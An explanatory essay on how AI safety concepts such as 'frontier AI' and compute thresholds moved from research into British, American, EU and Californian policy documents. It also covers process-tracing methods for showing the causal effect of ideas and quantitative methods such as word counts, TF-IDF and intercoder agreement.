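# How AI safety concepts pass from research into official policy documents

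## What does it mean for a research concept to enter official policy?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and since 2023 governments have adopted some of its vocabulary. In September 2023 the British government gave a team it had set up that spring a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce. It described "frontier AI" as highly capable models whose dangerous abilities might be "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". *Frontier AI Regulation*, a post by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research centre, had used exactly those words two months earlier.

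When a policy document uses the same wording as a research paper, it can be hard to tell why. Ministers may have changed their minds about AI because of the research, or they may have adopted a convenient phrase for something they already meant to do. The wording's effect also depends on where it appears. A definition in an announcement is not legally binding, but the same definition in a statute can require a company to report to a regulator or pay a fine.

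### Foundation models and training compute

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021. "General-purpose AI model" means nearly the same thing, but it is a legal category in the European Union's AI Act, which uses it for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable models at a given time. Some definitions, including the one from September 2023, add that the models could be dangerous.

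Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the data. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOPS, which usually means floating-point operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed. The UK government used FLOPS in that sense in the glossary of a 2023 discussion paper.

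A compute threshold is the total amount of computation above which a legal rule applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU set one at 10²⁵. Total compute is speed multiplied by time, so data-centre chips that together sustain 10¹⁹ operations per second would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the US figure and less than twelve days to reach the EU's. Lawmakers like these thresholds because more compute tends to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI.

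### Terms, concepts, frames and rules

Terms, concepts, frames and rules often enter policy separately, though people tend to speak of "an idea entering policy" as if they all moved together. A term is a word or phrase, and a concept is what the term means. A frame is a way of presenting a problem that favours some responses over others. A rule sets out who must do what.

Officials can use a term before it acquires its later meaning. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, cites a *China Daily* report from March 2018 in which China's science minister spoke of "frontier AI-related science issues". The minister meant cutting-edge research, with no suggestion of danger. A term that starts out with a careful definition can also become separated from it. In 2019 an expert group of the European Commission defined "trustworthy AI" as AI that is lawful,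 ethical and robust, and listed seven requirements under "ethical" alone. Stix (2022), in *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, warned that the phrase could be "washed out" as other bodies repeated it without the requirements.

A concept can also enter policy under other names, which a search for definitions of "frontier AI" alone would miss. Biden's order used the term "dual-use foundation models", the EU's act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, used "covered models". The definitions differ, but *Legal Considerations* treats them all as attempts to single out the most advanced models because those raise special problems.

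Frames are harder to identify, since a document may convey one through its tone. The UK government wrote in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the November 2023 summit, that "we are at a crossroads in human history". It focused the summit on misuse and loss of control and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other processes. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who writes on responsible innovation, complained that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary" and that the AI industry had set the agenda. This disagreement was about the frame, and it would have remained however "frontier" was defined. The summit imposed no legal duties, so the government had adopted the frame without an accompanying rule.

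Biden's executive order on AI contained two definitions of the models it covered. One described dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. The other was temporary and, for general-purpose models, consisted only of a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. California's SB 1047 used the same number to define the models it covered, but that definition did not mention dangerous abilities.

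### Grades of adoption

Official use of a concept comes in degrees, the weakest of which is a mention. On 19 September 2023, ministers told Parliament that the coming summit would seek a shared understanding of "the risks posed by frontier AI", but their statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), does not define "frontier AI". Six days later, the UK government published its summit introduction, which defined the term in different words from the research centre's.

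A concept can also become the name of an institution, which has a staff and a budget to work on it. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in spring 2023. But names can easily change. The body was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 2 November 2023 the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, dropping "frontier" from the title. The institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, still used the term when it called a survey of its test results the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

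A concept enters policy in the strongest sense when a legal duty depends on it. Biden's order required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the federal government, so the definition of that term determined which developers had to report.

How much weight a use deserves depends on the kind of document.

| Document | What it can commit a government to | Example |
|---|---|---|
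| Speech or press release | A political promise, sometimes money | The £100 million for the British taskforce |
| Discussion paper | Nothing, if the government disclaims it | British papers on the risks of frontier AI |
| Guidance | The government's current reading of a term, which ministers can revise without a vote | The British summit introduction |
| International declaration | A political undertaking between states that no court enforces | Bletchley Declaration |
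| US executive order | Duties on federal agencies, and on companies where an existing statute allows it; a later president can revoke it | Biden's order, revoked in January 2025 |
| Agency regulation | Binding duties within the limits of a statute | The detailed reporting conditions that Biden told the Commerce Department to write |
| Statute | Duties that last until the legislature changes them or a court strikes them down | EU AI Act |

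The lower rows have disadvantages as well as advantages compared with the upper ones. *Legal Considerations* points out that an agency can update a regulation faster than Congress can amend a law, and usually knows more about the technology. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and survives legal challenges that would defeat a regulation.

Officials can settle on a concept in papers that don't commit them to any policy. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* is labelled "Not a statement of government policy", yet its first lines refer to "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI. The government also published the summit's discussion summaries as chair of the meeting and "not as a UK government policy document".

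### What governments do with research

Carol Weiss, an American scholar of social policy, worked on this question in the 1970s, and most later work starts from hers. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), as summarized by AcaWiki, describes seven ways in which governments use research. Researchers hope for the problem-solving kind, in which officials facing a decision get the information they lack from a study. Weiss thought this rare because the findings must be clear and well supported, reach the right people while they are still deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. When single studies did have a direct effect, it was usually on "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions".

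What Weiss called enlightenment was more common. Concepts and theories gradually influence how officials and the informed public think, and nobody can point to the study responsible. Weiss's main claim in an earlier article, quoted by Conaway, was that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Weiss did not think enlightenment was always good, because wrong generalisations spread along with sound ones and sensational findings get more attention than important ones.

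Two of the other models are less flattering to officials. In the political model, decision-makers have already taken a position and use research to support it. In the tactical model, an agency funds a study to deflect criticism or allies itself with well-known researchers for prestige, and the content of the research hardly matters. In the remaining three models, basic research leads directly to application, policy develops through a back-and-forth among researchers, officials, journalists and interest groups, or, more loosely, research and policy both follow the intellectual fashions of their time.

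According to *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, later scholars such as Pelz and Beyer worked mainly with three categories of research use, which are now standard. Instrumental use means research directly informs a particular decision. Conceptual use means it changes how officials understand an issue. Symbolic use means officials cite it to justify a position they hold for other reasons. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* (2021) lists a fourth, imposed use, where officials consult research because their organisation requires it.

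Surveys of officials broadly support Weiss. *Looking for interaction* (2012) found that conceptual use was the most common kind among Dutch local health officials. In *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* (2015), staff of public health agencies who used research did so mainly for conceptual purposes, and used other kinds of information when deciding on a specific action. Both studies are about health, where officials have far more settled evidence than anyone had about advanced AI in 2023, so they are only a rough guide to what happened in AI policy.

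Symbolic use is hard to establish. *Looking both ways*, a 2018 review of ways to measure the influence of research, notes that policymakers may not admit to it or even be aware of it, so the investigator has to judge their motives. Research can also influence a decision without the decision-makers' knowledge. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without knowing that research supports it. *Evidence-informed policymaking in practice* observes that one decision can involve several of Weiss's seven models of research use at once.

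The British case shows how hard it is to tell whether research shaped a policy or only supplied wording for it. According to O'Callaghan (2023), in *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023 and was keen to raise Britain's standing in the world. The research centre's definition came out in July, too late to affect the decision to hold a summit. It may well have affected what officials thought the summit was about, or it may just have supplied respectable wording. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government credited research-driven reports by its own departments with having "laid the groundwork for an international agreement" on assessing the science of AI safety. This is a claim of direct influence, but it is of limited help because the government had every reason to make it. Choosing between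 the readings requires evidence about who knew what, and when.

### Why wording matters in law

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Some of that variety is harmless, because people define AI for different purposes. Engineers want to describe what they are trying to build, and social scientists want to study its effects. But a loose definition is harmful in regulation, because the definition in a statute determines which companies and models the law covers and how much power the enforcing agency has.

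A single word can change which models a bill covers. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations *or* if it could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. This would have included efficient models that reach high performance with little compute. In the final version, a model's training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded any future model that became cheap to train, however much compute it used. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither version took effect.

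Definitions also differ across borders. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP exceeds the EU's threshold, so EU law presumes it has "high impact capabilities", but it would have fallen below the threshold in Biden's order. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says such definitions may drift further apart. It notes that the European Commission can amend its threshold by itself, while California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires only a yearly reassessment.

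Researchers lose control of a term once it is in a statute. Maas points out that courts in many countries read legal terms according to their ordinary meaning, so a judge might interpret "frontier AI" differently from specialists. The technology can also change until the definition no longer fits, a problem Maas calls "governance misspecification". In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As chips got faster, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls became less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries.

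### Timeline

- **August 2021:** Stanford researchers introduce the term "foundation model".
- **April 2023:** The British government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce.
- **May 2023:** Shevlane and colleagues publish *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, on testing models for dangerous capabilities.
- **6 July 2023:** Anderljung and colleagues publish the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023); the research centre's summary follows on 10 July.
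- **7 September 2023:** The British team becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- **25 September 2023:** The British government publishes its own definition of frontier AI.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Governments at the British summit agree the Bletchley Declaration, with what the UK government called "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI".
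- **May 2024:** AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **February 2025:** Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **August 2025:** The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
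- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026.
- **August 2026:** The European Commission gains the power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

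## How can the effect of an idea be traced?

Process tracing is a method for finding out why a particular event happened by examining the steps that led to it. Typical questions include why the Cold War ended peacefully and why the American incarceration rate rose so much in four decades (Wang, 2026). Nobody can rerun such events with one cause removed, and few have enough close parallels for statistics. The investigator instead works out what evidence each possible cause would have left, such as a letter, an appointment or an odd clause in a law, and looks for it.

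Ideational process tracing is a method for tracing the effects of beliefs. It suits cases like that of the British government and "frontier AI", where it is unclear whether research changed a decision or only supplied the wording for it. The political scientist Alan Jacobs explained the method in "Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas", a chapter in *Process Tracing*, a 2014 handbook edited by Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel.

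### What makes an explanation ideational

Jacobs calls an explanation ideational if the content of people's beliefs influences what they choose and those beliefs are not wholly a product of their material situation when choosing. Beliefs here include values, views about cause and effect, descriptions of the world and analogies with past events.

Almost every theory of politics would count as ideational without the condition about the material situation, because people in almost every theory act on what they believe. A finance minister who raises spending because unemployment has gone up is acting on a belief about unemployment, but anyone else in the job would have formed the same belief from the facts, so the explanation is material. If two ministers face the same unemployment, and one spends while the other cuts because they learned different economics, the explanation is ideational. Both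 ministers may be rational, each choosing what seems the best means to an end. Their beliefs may even have material causes further back, such as an earlier depression, as long as the present situation did not produce them.

*Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, an earlier working paper (Jacobs, 2011), adds that decision-makers must hold the idea sincerely. This excludes symbolic, or strategic, use of the idea, however often politicians cite it.

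An investigator therefore has three things to show:

- The decision-makers held the idea.
- The idea shaped this particular choice.
- The idea had a source outside the situation they were facing.

### Why this is hard to show

Public statements are a poor guide to what politicians believe. Politicians have reasons to hide self-interest and to present their decisions as good policy, so anyone who takes them at their word will overrate the influence of respectable ideas, underrate that of self-interest, and miss disreputable ideas, such as racist ones. Memoirs and interviews have the same defect, since former ministers still have reputations to protect. Reading the texts more carefully does not solve this. Friberg Fernros (2025) argues in *Addressing the Ideational Turn* that analysing the content of ideas describes them but cannot by itself establish causes. Establishing causes also requires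 comparisons over time or between places.

Thinking is also unobservable. An interest group has to lobby and bargain to block a bill, and other people see at least some of this, but a belief affects decisions mostly inside one person's head. An investigator can prove that a minister held a belief and still be unable to show that the minister applied it to the decision in question.

The third obstacle is that ideas and interests usually coincide. Voters and party leaders tend to pick people who already agree with them. A socially conservative member of the US Congress probably holds those views sincerely and probably also represents conservative voters, so belief and electoral interest explain the member's voting record equally well. Changes in the world can also make ideas and interests coincide. In the 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev and his allies spoke of "new thinking" about security, but Western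 rearmament and a weak economy gave the Soviet Union good reason to seek better relations anyway. Jacobs points out that this was probably no accident, because the strategic situation had either helped to make sincere new thinking credible or given Soviet leaders a reason to feign it.

There are also many material explanations to exclude, and even a single motive can produce several. A minister who wants to win the next election might court voters in the centre or reward loyal supporters, and these strategies can require opposite policies.

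### Eight tests

Jacobs proposes eight tests, which look for traces of an idea in different places. Some are what political scientists call hoop tests, which can only rule out an explanation. For example, an idea cannot have influenced decision-makers it never reached, but it may have reached them and still made no difference.

| Test | What to look for | What it can establish | What it cannot establish alone |
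|---|---|---|---|
| Private communication | Officials reasoning from the idea behind closed doors | That they held the idea and applied it to this choice | That they were sincere: they may have been trying to win over colleagues, or edited the record |
| Stability over time | The same beliefs and choices while material pressures change | That those pressures did not produce the belief or the choices | That no other, unchanging interest was at work |
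| Sequence within a decision | Who was involved when an option disappeared | That people who joined later did not remove it | That those involved earlier were not anticipating what the others wanted |
| Differences between actors | Whether people's positions match their exposure to the idea or their material stakes | Which of the two better explains the positions | That nothing else sets the exposed people apart |
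| Origins | An earlier source outside the decision | That the idea existed independently | That officials did not pick it because it suited them |
| Paths of transmission | Contacts that could have brought the idea to decision-makers | That it was available in time | That anyone believed or used it |
| Carriers | People known to hold the idea moving into posts with authority | That the idea was inside government when policy changed | That politicians did not appoint them to provide cover |
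| Detailed content of the decision | Provisions that serve the idea's goal, above all costly ones | Which motives the decision fits | Whose motive it was, if the decision was a compromise |

### Private records and long periods

Jacobs's own research on pensions shows what a good archive can provide. It compares pre-funded state pensions, where the government builds up a fund to meet future commitments, with pay-as-you-go pensions, where each year's taxes cover that year's payments. When Germany was designing the world's first public pension scheme, which dates from 1889, officials privately discussed it as a form of insurance and reasoned much as an insurer would. The records contain no discussion of the danger that later governments might raid the fund, though political misappropriation had wiped it out within thirty years. In countries where officials saw pensions as redistribution, they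 often raised this danger.

An absence like this is evidence only if the record is good enough. The German transcripts were fairly complete and came from several bodies, and some of the people present would have strengthened their own case by mentioning the danger. But officials may leave a belief unspoken because everyone in the room shares it.

The test of stability over time requires evidence from a longer period. Judith Goldstein's study of American trade policy, which Jacobs describes, covers more than a century. After the Second World War, Congress and successive presidents kept reducing tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened and organised industries lobbied for protection. If those pressures had driven policy, it should have changed.

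Sometimes, though, a change of policy supports the ideational explanation. Peter Hall studied British governments' attachment to Keynesian economics, the doctrine that a government should manage total demand through taxing and spending. Policymakers kept to it through most of the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were both high, and gave it up after repeated failures that it could not explain. Hall treats this as learning. But such theories seldom specify in advance how much failure it takes to change people's minds, so they can be made to fit almost any date for the change.

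### Sequence: British pensions in 1925

In 1925 the British government chose pay-as-you-go for its new pension scheme. Electoral motives could explain this, because pay-as-you-go costs voters less and gives them larger pensions in the early years. The idea that elected governments cannot be trusted to leave a large fund alone also supported pay-as-you-go, so the decision as a whole fits both explanations.

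Jacobs traces the effect of an idea by looking at the order of events. Conservative ministers first designed a scheme with full pre-funding, the less popular choice, and sent it to an interdepartmental committee of civil servants. According to an internal report, the committee rejected it because it believed politicians would not resist short-term pressure to spend the money, a view that already had a long history in Whitehall. Jacobs found no evidence that anyone in office considered pre-funding again.

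So the people with the strongest electoral motives had proposed the unpopular option, and it disappeared after people who never had to face the voters rejected it. This is strong evidence against the electoral explanation, but it could mislead in two ways. The civil servants may have dropped a plan they expected ministers to reject later, or ministers may have sent it to the committee hoping it would be rejected. Jacobs thinks both are unlikely because ministers had designed the plan themselves. This is a good reason to doubt the first possibility but a weaker reason to doubt the second, since a minister who wanted credit for prudence without the unpopularity might have designed the plan and hoped the committee would reject it.

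Investigators can also divide a case by person instead of by stage. Andrew Bennett did this in studying Soviet and Russian military interventions. The Russian army stood to gain resources and influence from a war in Chechnya, but veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among its fiercest opponents within the military. They belonged to the same institution as their colleagues but had learned different lessons about the use of force. If investigators can measure people's real positions well, a pattern like this supports the ideational explanation and counts against the material one.

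### Carriers: Keynesian economists in Washington and Whitehall

The first step in testing how an idea spread is to find its source. Goldstein traced postwar free-trade ideas to American economics departments, which had been working on them decades earlier. Such sources are usually easy to find, because people with new ideas tend to publicise them. If there is no source, the claim that the idea shaped the decision is doubtful, unless the decision-maker came up with the idea privately. The next step is to find a route from the source to the decision-makers. Erik Bleich, for example, showed that influential British Labour politicians encountered the view that civil penalties were the best way to deal with discrimination when they visited North America and studied its race-relations laws.

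Carriers, the people who bring an idea into government, can provide stronger evidence because they often left a record of their views before entering government, when they had less reason to disguise them. Jacobs's main example is Margaret Weir's comparison of Keynesian economics in the United States and Britain. The United States adopted Keynesian policies earlier, but they lasted longer in Britain.

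Weir's explanation concerns who could get a government job. Washington had many political appointees, high turnover and no single centre of economic policy, so Keynesian economists quickly found posts in federal agencies and councils during the 1930s. For the same reasons, they could not coordinate policy across the government, and their positions were never secure because the president could dismiss them. In Britain, the Treasury had a near-monopoly on economic policy, career officials ran it, and its recruitment procedures kept out newcomers with new ideas. The Second World War temporarily weakened the Treasury's authority, and Keynesian economists, including Keynes, came in to help manage the wartime economy. Afterwards, the rigid structure that had excluded them protected them, and their principles dominated British economic policy for about thirty years.

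The explanation's great strength is that it accounts for the timing in both countries. It would fail if politicians had picked the economists to justify policies they already wanted. To address this, Jacobs suggests looking at later decisions, because advisers in permanent posts may keep influencing policy long after the politicians who chose them have left. The evidence is still a correlation. The war that brought the economists into the Treasury also transformed the British economy, which might have made Keynesian policies attractive to other advisers too.

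### Content: Chinese arms control

An idea can reach policymakers and still turn out not to have affected their decision. Alastair Iain Johnston examined why China appeared to become more cooperative on arms control in the 1980s and 1990s. One possibility was that Chinese officials had absorbed new ideas about international security from foreign experts. Johnston found that many officials had spent time at Western security institutes or taken part in meetings and training programmes with American organisations that favoured arms control. Much of this contact took place before the policy changed.

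Johnston then looked at which arms control agreements China had accepted. Chinese leaders had mostly cooperated when an agreement placed few constraints on their armed forces, and had rejected agreements that would have imposed substantial, binding limits. If they had come to believe that arms control made China more secure, they should have accepted some of the more restrictive agreements. China's behavior was much what one would expect from a government trying to improve its image, and Johnston concluded that the new ideas had not caused the shift.

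Sacrifices are useful evidence because people rarely make them just for show. But most government decisions are compromises, so a weak agreement might mean that the idea persuaded some officials but not others who could block the decision. According to Jacobs, an investigator can check this. If the decision departs from the idea in ways that match a particular opponent's demands, the idea may have mattered to the people on the other side.

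### Can ideas be causes at all?

Yee (1996), in *The Causal Effects of Ideas on Policies*, accepted that ideas affect policy but thought political scientists had failed to show how. Correlations between beliefs and policies were not enough, since some other factor might produce both. Yee considered process tracing better, but objected that it shows the steps officials took from a belief to a decision without explaining why the belief led them to take those steps.

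Yuen Foong Khong's study of American decisions in the Vietnam War used minutes and correspondence to show that officials repeatedly compared Vietnam with the Korean War and with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Jacobs considers this one of the most striking uses of private records. Yee is less satisfied with Khong's argument that the Korean analogy explained why the United States chose gradual escalation over harsher options. American leaders also feared nuclear war with China and the Soviet Union and did not want to mobilise the reserves, and those reasons might have been sufficient without any analogy. The two assessments are compatible, because Khong's documents are good evidence of how officials reasoned but much weaker evidence that they would have chosen differently without the analogies.

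This goes back to an older dispute about whether meanings can be causes. One group of scholars says they cannot, so social science, which looks for causes, should leave them alone. Another agrees that they cannot but thinks social science should instead study what actions mean to the people involved. Yee drew on a middle position from the philosopher Brian Fay, who held that shared meanings have "quasi-causal" effects. They make some actions seem reasonable or respectable and others unthinkable, without forcing anyone to act. Yee complained that scholars who looked for causes tended to neglect what made ideas persuasive, while those who studied their persuasiveness tended to neglect their effects.

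Jacobs's method works only if an investigator can separate ideas from interests, from the people who hold them and from the decisions they are supposed to explain. He answers doubts about mechanism by drawing a more exact prediction from psychology. In the German study, for instance, he predicted that officials would talk about insurance, and also that even opponents of a fund would overlook arguments outside the insurance model, which would be strange if they were merely using whatever arguments helped them. This does not settle the philosophical question, but it makes the ideational explanation falsifiable.

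Recent work returns to the part that Jacobs set aside. *Interpretive Process Tracing?* (Van Meegdenburg, 2026) argues that process tracing developed within a broadly positivist framework, concerned with regular connections between causes and effects, and asks how researchers who study meaning could use it. The introduction to a set of articles on this in the journal Policy & Politics (2026) presents the interpretive version as a complement to the standard one. One of the articles traces how poverty came to be recognised as a policy problem in Germany, and another treats the spread of policies as a process in which people make meaning. Kaas, Cecchini and Beach (2025) argue that some process tracing follows what people do but neglects their social setting, while some focuses so much on the setting that it loses track of what people do.

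### How much did the idea matter?

Parsons (2002), in *Showing Ideas as Causes*, took up a more practical objection. Even if ideas have some effect, a sceptic can always say that the investigator has underestimated material pressures. Process tracing that follows a single course of events is vulnerable to this objection because it shows little about what would have happened without the idea.

Parsons's solution was to compare people in nearly the same position. Suppose two French diplomats in 1950 have similar backgrounds and party sympathies and work in the same office. If one wants a federation with Germany and the other an informal partnership with Britain, their circumstances cannot easily explain the difference. If the same disagreement appears within parties, ministries and economic groups across the country, and persists while the government makes major decisions, then material interests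 did not determine a single choice. Parsons also required evidence, from what people said and wrote, that their beliefs really differed.

France in 1950 fitted this description. Foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a supranational authority, partly independent of national governments. Parsons calls this the "community" approach. A "confederal" camp preferred looser cooperation alongside Britain, and a "traditional" camp wanted to rely on alliances and direct controls over Germany. All three camps had members in each of the main governing parties. Parsons estimates that only about 110 of the coalition's 413 members were early supporters of Schuman.

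The result is more surprising because the community and traditional camps both ranked the confederal plan second. If the three camps were equal in size, that plan would have beaten either of the others by two to one in a straight vote. Schuman's plan won because he controlled the agenda as foreign minister, a post he did not owe to his views on Europe. He negotiated the treaty first, then presented it as the only remaining way to supervise Germany and made concessions on colonial policy to win votes.

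Parsons does not conclude that ideas mattered more than material conditions, and thinks it meaningless to assign percentages to causes. Material conditions had ruled out war and economic isolation, and leaders' ideas determined which of three kinds of cooperation France pursued. This partly answers Yee's objection, because it identifies what would probably have happened if a leader with different beliefs had held the same post. However, many of the figures are estimates, partly because French leaders avoided parliamentary votes that would have set the three options against each other.

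### Choosing cases and mechanisms

Parsons chose France because its disagreements over Europe cut across the usual political lines, which made the effect of ideas easier to see. He accepts that such cases cannot show that ideas matter everywhere. Jacobs points out that researchers who keep picking decisions in which ideas probably mattered will overstate the influence of ideas overall. Such cases are good for developing a theory, but to test one fairly, researchers should choose cases in a way that doesn't depend on how likely ideas were to matter, for example by looking for a wide range of outcomes. A harder test is to pick decisions where material stakes were high and strongly favoured the choice made. Good evidence that beliefs shaped such a decision counts for more.

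Investigators can also miss an influence that was real. The German pension study was convincing because it tested a precise prediction, but that precision could also have made its conclusion wrong. If the idea of insurance had changed officials' goals, for example, and not what they paid attention to, Jacobs would not have found the predicted pattern and might have dismissed the idea's influence. He recommends that investigators consider several mechanisms, or search the evidence for others if the first one fails and then test those on new evidence. But the more mechanisms a theory allows, the easier it becomes to find something that fits. Parsons's method can miss influence too, because it detects ideas through disagreement and cannot detect the ones that everybody shares.

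Some researchers now express these judgements as probabilities, using Bayes' rule. They start with a probability that an explanation is true, then revise it according to how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false. Suppose the starting probability that an idea influenced a decision is 50%, and an investigator searches for evidence that officials had encountered the idea. The investigator would expect to find such evidence 95% of the time if the idea had influenced the decision and 60% of the time if it had not. Finding it raises the probability only to about 61%, while failing to find it lowers the probability to about 11%. But if the archives are so poor that the chances of finding the evidence are 50% and 30%, a failed search lowers the probability only to about 42%.

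In *Process Analytics in Political Science*, Checkel (2024), who co-edited the handbook containing Jacobs's chapter, agrees that Bayesian reasoning has made process tracing more rigorous. But he thinks the method is starting to "hit a wall", because researchers who attach numbers to hypotheses end up breaking a continuous process into separate snapshots. He also complains that process tracers pay too little attention to collecting good data through interviews, archives and fieldwork. The calculation above depends on that work, since only someone who knows how the officials kept their records can judge how likely it is that a missing document ever existed.

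## What do word counts, citations and quotations show?

Governments keep most internal papers closed for years, so researchers studying the events of 2023 have few of the private records that process tracing depends on. Official publications are available immediately and in large numbers. Measuring them can show when a concept appeared, how widely it spread and sometimes which text the drafters copied, but it shows much less about whether the concept changed anyone's decisions.

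### Counting words

The simplest method is to search a set of documents for a term and count how many contain it each year. Historians of a phrase such as "frontier AI" use the same kind of search to find its earliest uses. Two figures describe how well a search works: precision, the share of hits that concern the concept, and recall, the share of relevant passages that the search finds.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in companies' annual reports, gives examples of what lowers precision. Its search list included "AI safety", "AI risk" and "AI governance", along with many technical terms. A case-insensitive search for "ai" also finds "Shanghai" and "Chairman", so the researchers made searches for such terms case-sensitive. That didn't help with "ML", which can mean machine learning or, in a water company's report, megalitres. "LLM" can mean a large language model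 or a law degree, and it appears in directors' biographies. The researchers therefore had a language model read the passages the search found and discard those unrelated to AI. They also left broad terms such as "data analytics" off the list, which raises precision but lowers recall, because some companies describe their AI in those terms.

False hits are most misleading when their number changes over time. In an invented example, a researcher searches a government's AI documents for "alignment" to find out whether the government is paying more attention to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In 2024 the government introduces a template in which departments confirm their "alignment with the national AI strategy", which adds hits that have nothing to do with that problem.

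| Invented figures | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents searched | 100 | 200 |
| Documents containing "alignment" | 10 | 50 |
| Of these, about AI alignment | 6 | 12 |
| Of these, about something else | 4 | 38 |
| Apparent share of documents on AI alignment | 10% | 25% |
| True share | 6% | 6% |

Attention to alignment has not grown, but it appears to have grown two and a half times because precision fell from 60% in 2022 to 24% in 2024. To catch the error, the researcher has to read a sample of the hits from each year. A researcher who checked only the 2022 hits and assumed that precision stayed the same would estimate 30 relevant documents in 2024, or 15%, and wrongly report a rise.

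Reading the hits does nothing for recall: a search for "frontier AI" will still miss the "dual-use foundation models" of Biden's order.

Raw counts also give too much weight to words that appear everywhere. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) looked for the words that distinguish AI policy texts with different aims. They had 20 texts on safety and security, 28 on industrial policy, and smaller groups on national security, civil rights and antitrust. They used a standard weighting called TF-IDF, which in its simplest form multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a document by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. If every document contains "AI", the logarithm is zero and the word drops out. The scores measure what a text emphasises compared with the rest of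 the collection, so they depend on which documents are included. Carvão and colleagues state explicitly that they measure emphasis, not whether a policy would work.

### Readers who sort definitions and frames

A human reader can recognise a concept even when the wording changes. In content analysis, researchers write a codebook that defines categories. Several readers, known as coders, then separately assign passages to the categories and compare their answers.

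*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) used this method to compare AI researchers' definitions of "artificial intelligence" with those in policy documents. Its four categories come from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They distinguish definitions that compare machines with humans from those that describe an ideal, such as achieving a specified goal, and definitions about thinking from those about behaviour. The policy documents came from an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit organisation. The inventory held 83 documents in July 2019, and the study analysed the 40 that were in English and had "artificial intelligence" in the title.

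Krafft and colleagues found that 57% of the definitions in these documents compared AI with humans. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. By contrast, 72% of the researchers who wrote their own definition described an ideal. Only 18 people wrote one, but in a second survey, of 86 researchers, 65% preferred an example of the ideal kind. Krafft and colleagues worried that human-like definitions would draw regulators' attention to hypothetical future systems and away from those already in use.

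The difference is probably real, but it is not quite a difference between researchers and officials, because companies and campaigning organisations wrote some of the documents, and Microsoft and OpenAI were among the publishers. At least two of the three coders agreed in 95% of cases, which is less impressive than it looks because three people choosing at random among four equally likely categories would do so 62.5% of the time.

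To check their own judgement, the team also counted the definitions that contained the word "human". It appeared in 62% of those from policy documents and 28% of those from researchers. This difference points the same way as their judgement, but the count can misclassify definitions. Krafft and colleagues recommend a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, because it describes what AI does and makes clear that people set its goals. It refers to "human-defined objectives", so the count would wrongly include it among the definitions that compare AI with humans. The count would also miss Microsoft's phrase "capable of learning from experience, much as people do", which makes the comparison without using the word "human".

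Cohen's kappa is a better measure of agreement than the raw percentage because it allows for chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which studies official advice to schools from 35 American states and Puerto Rico, reports both figures. Two coders gave the same answer 86.3% of the time, and kappa was 0.73, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 49% of the time.

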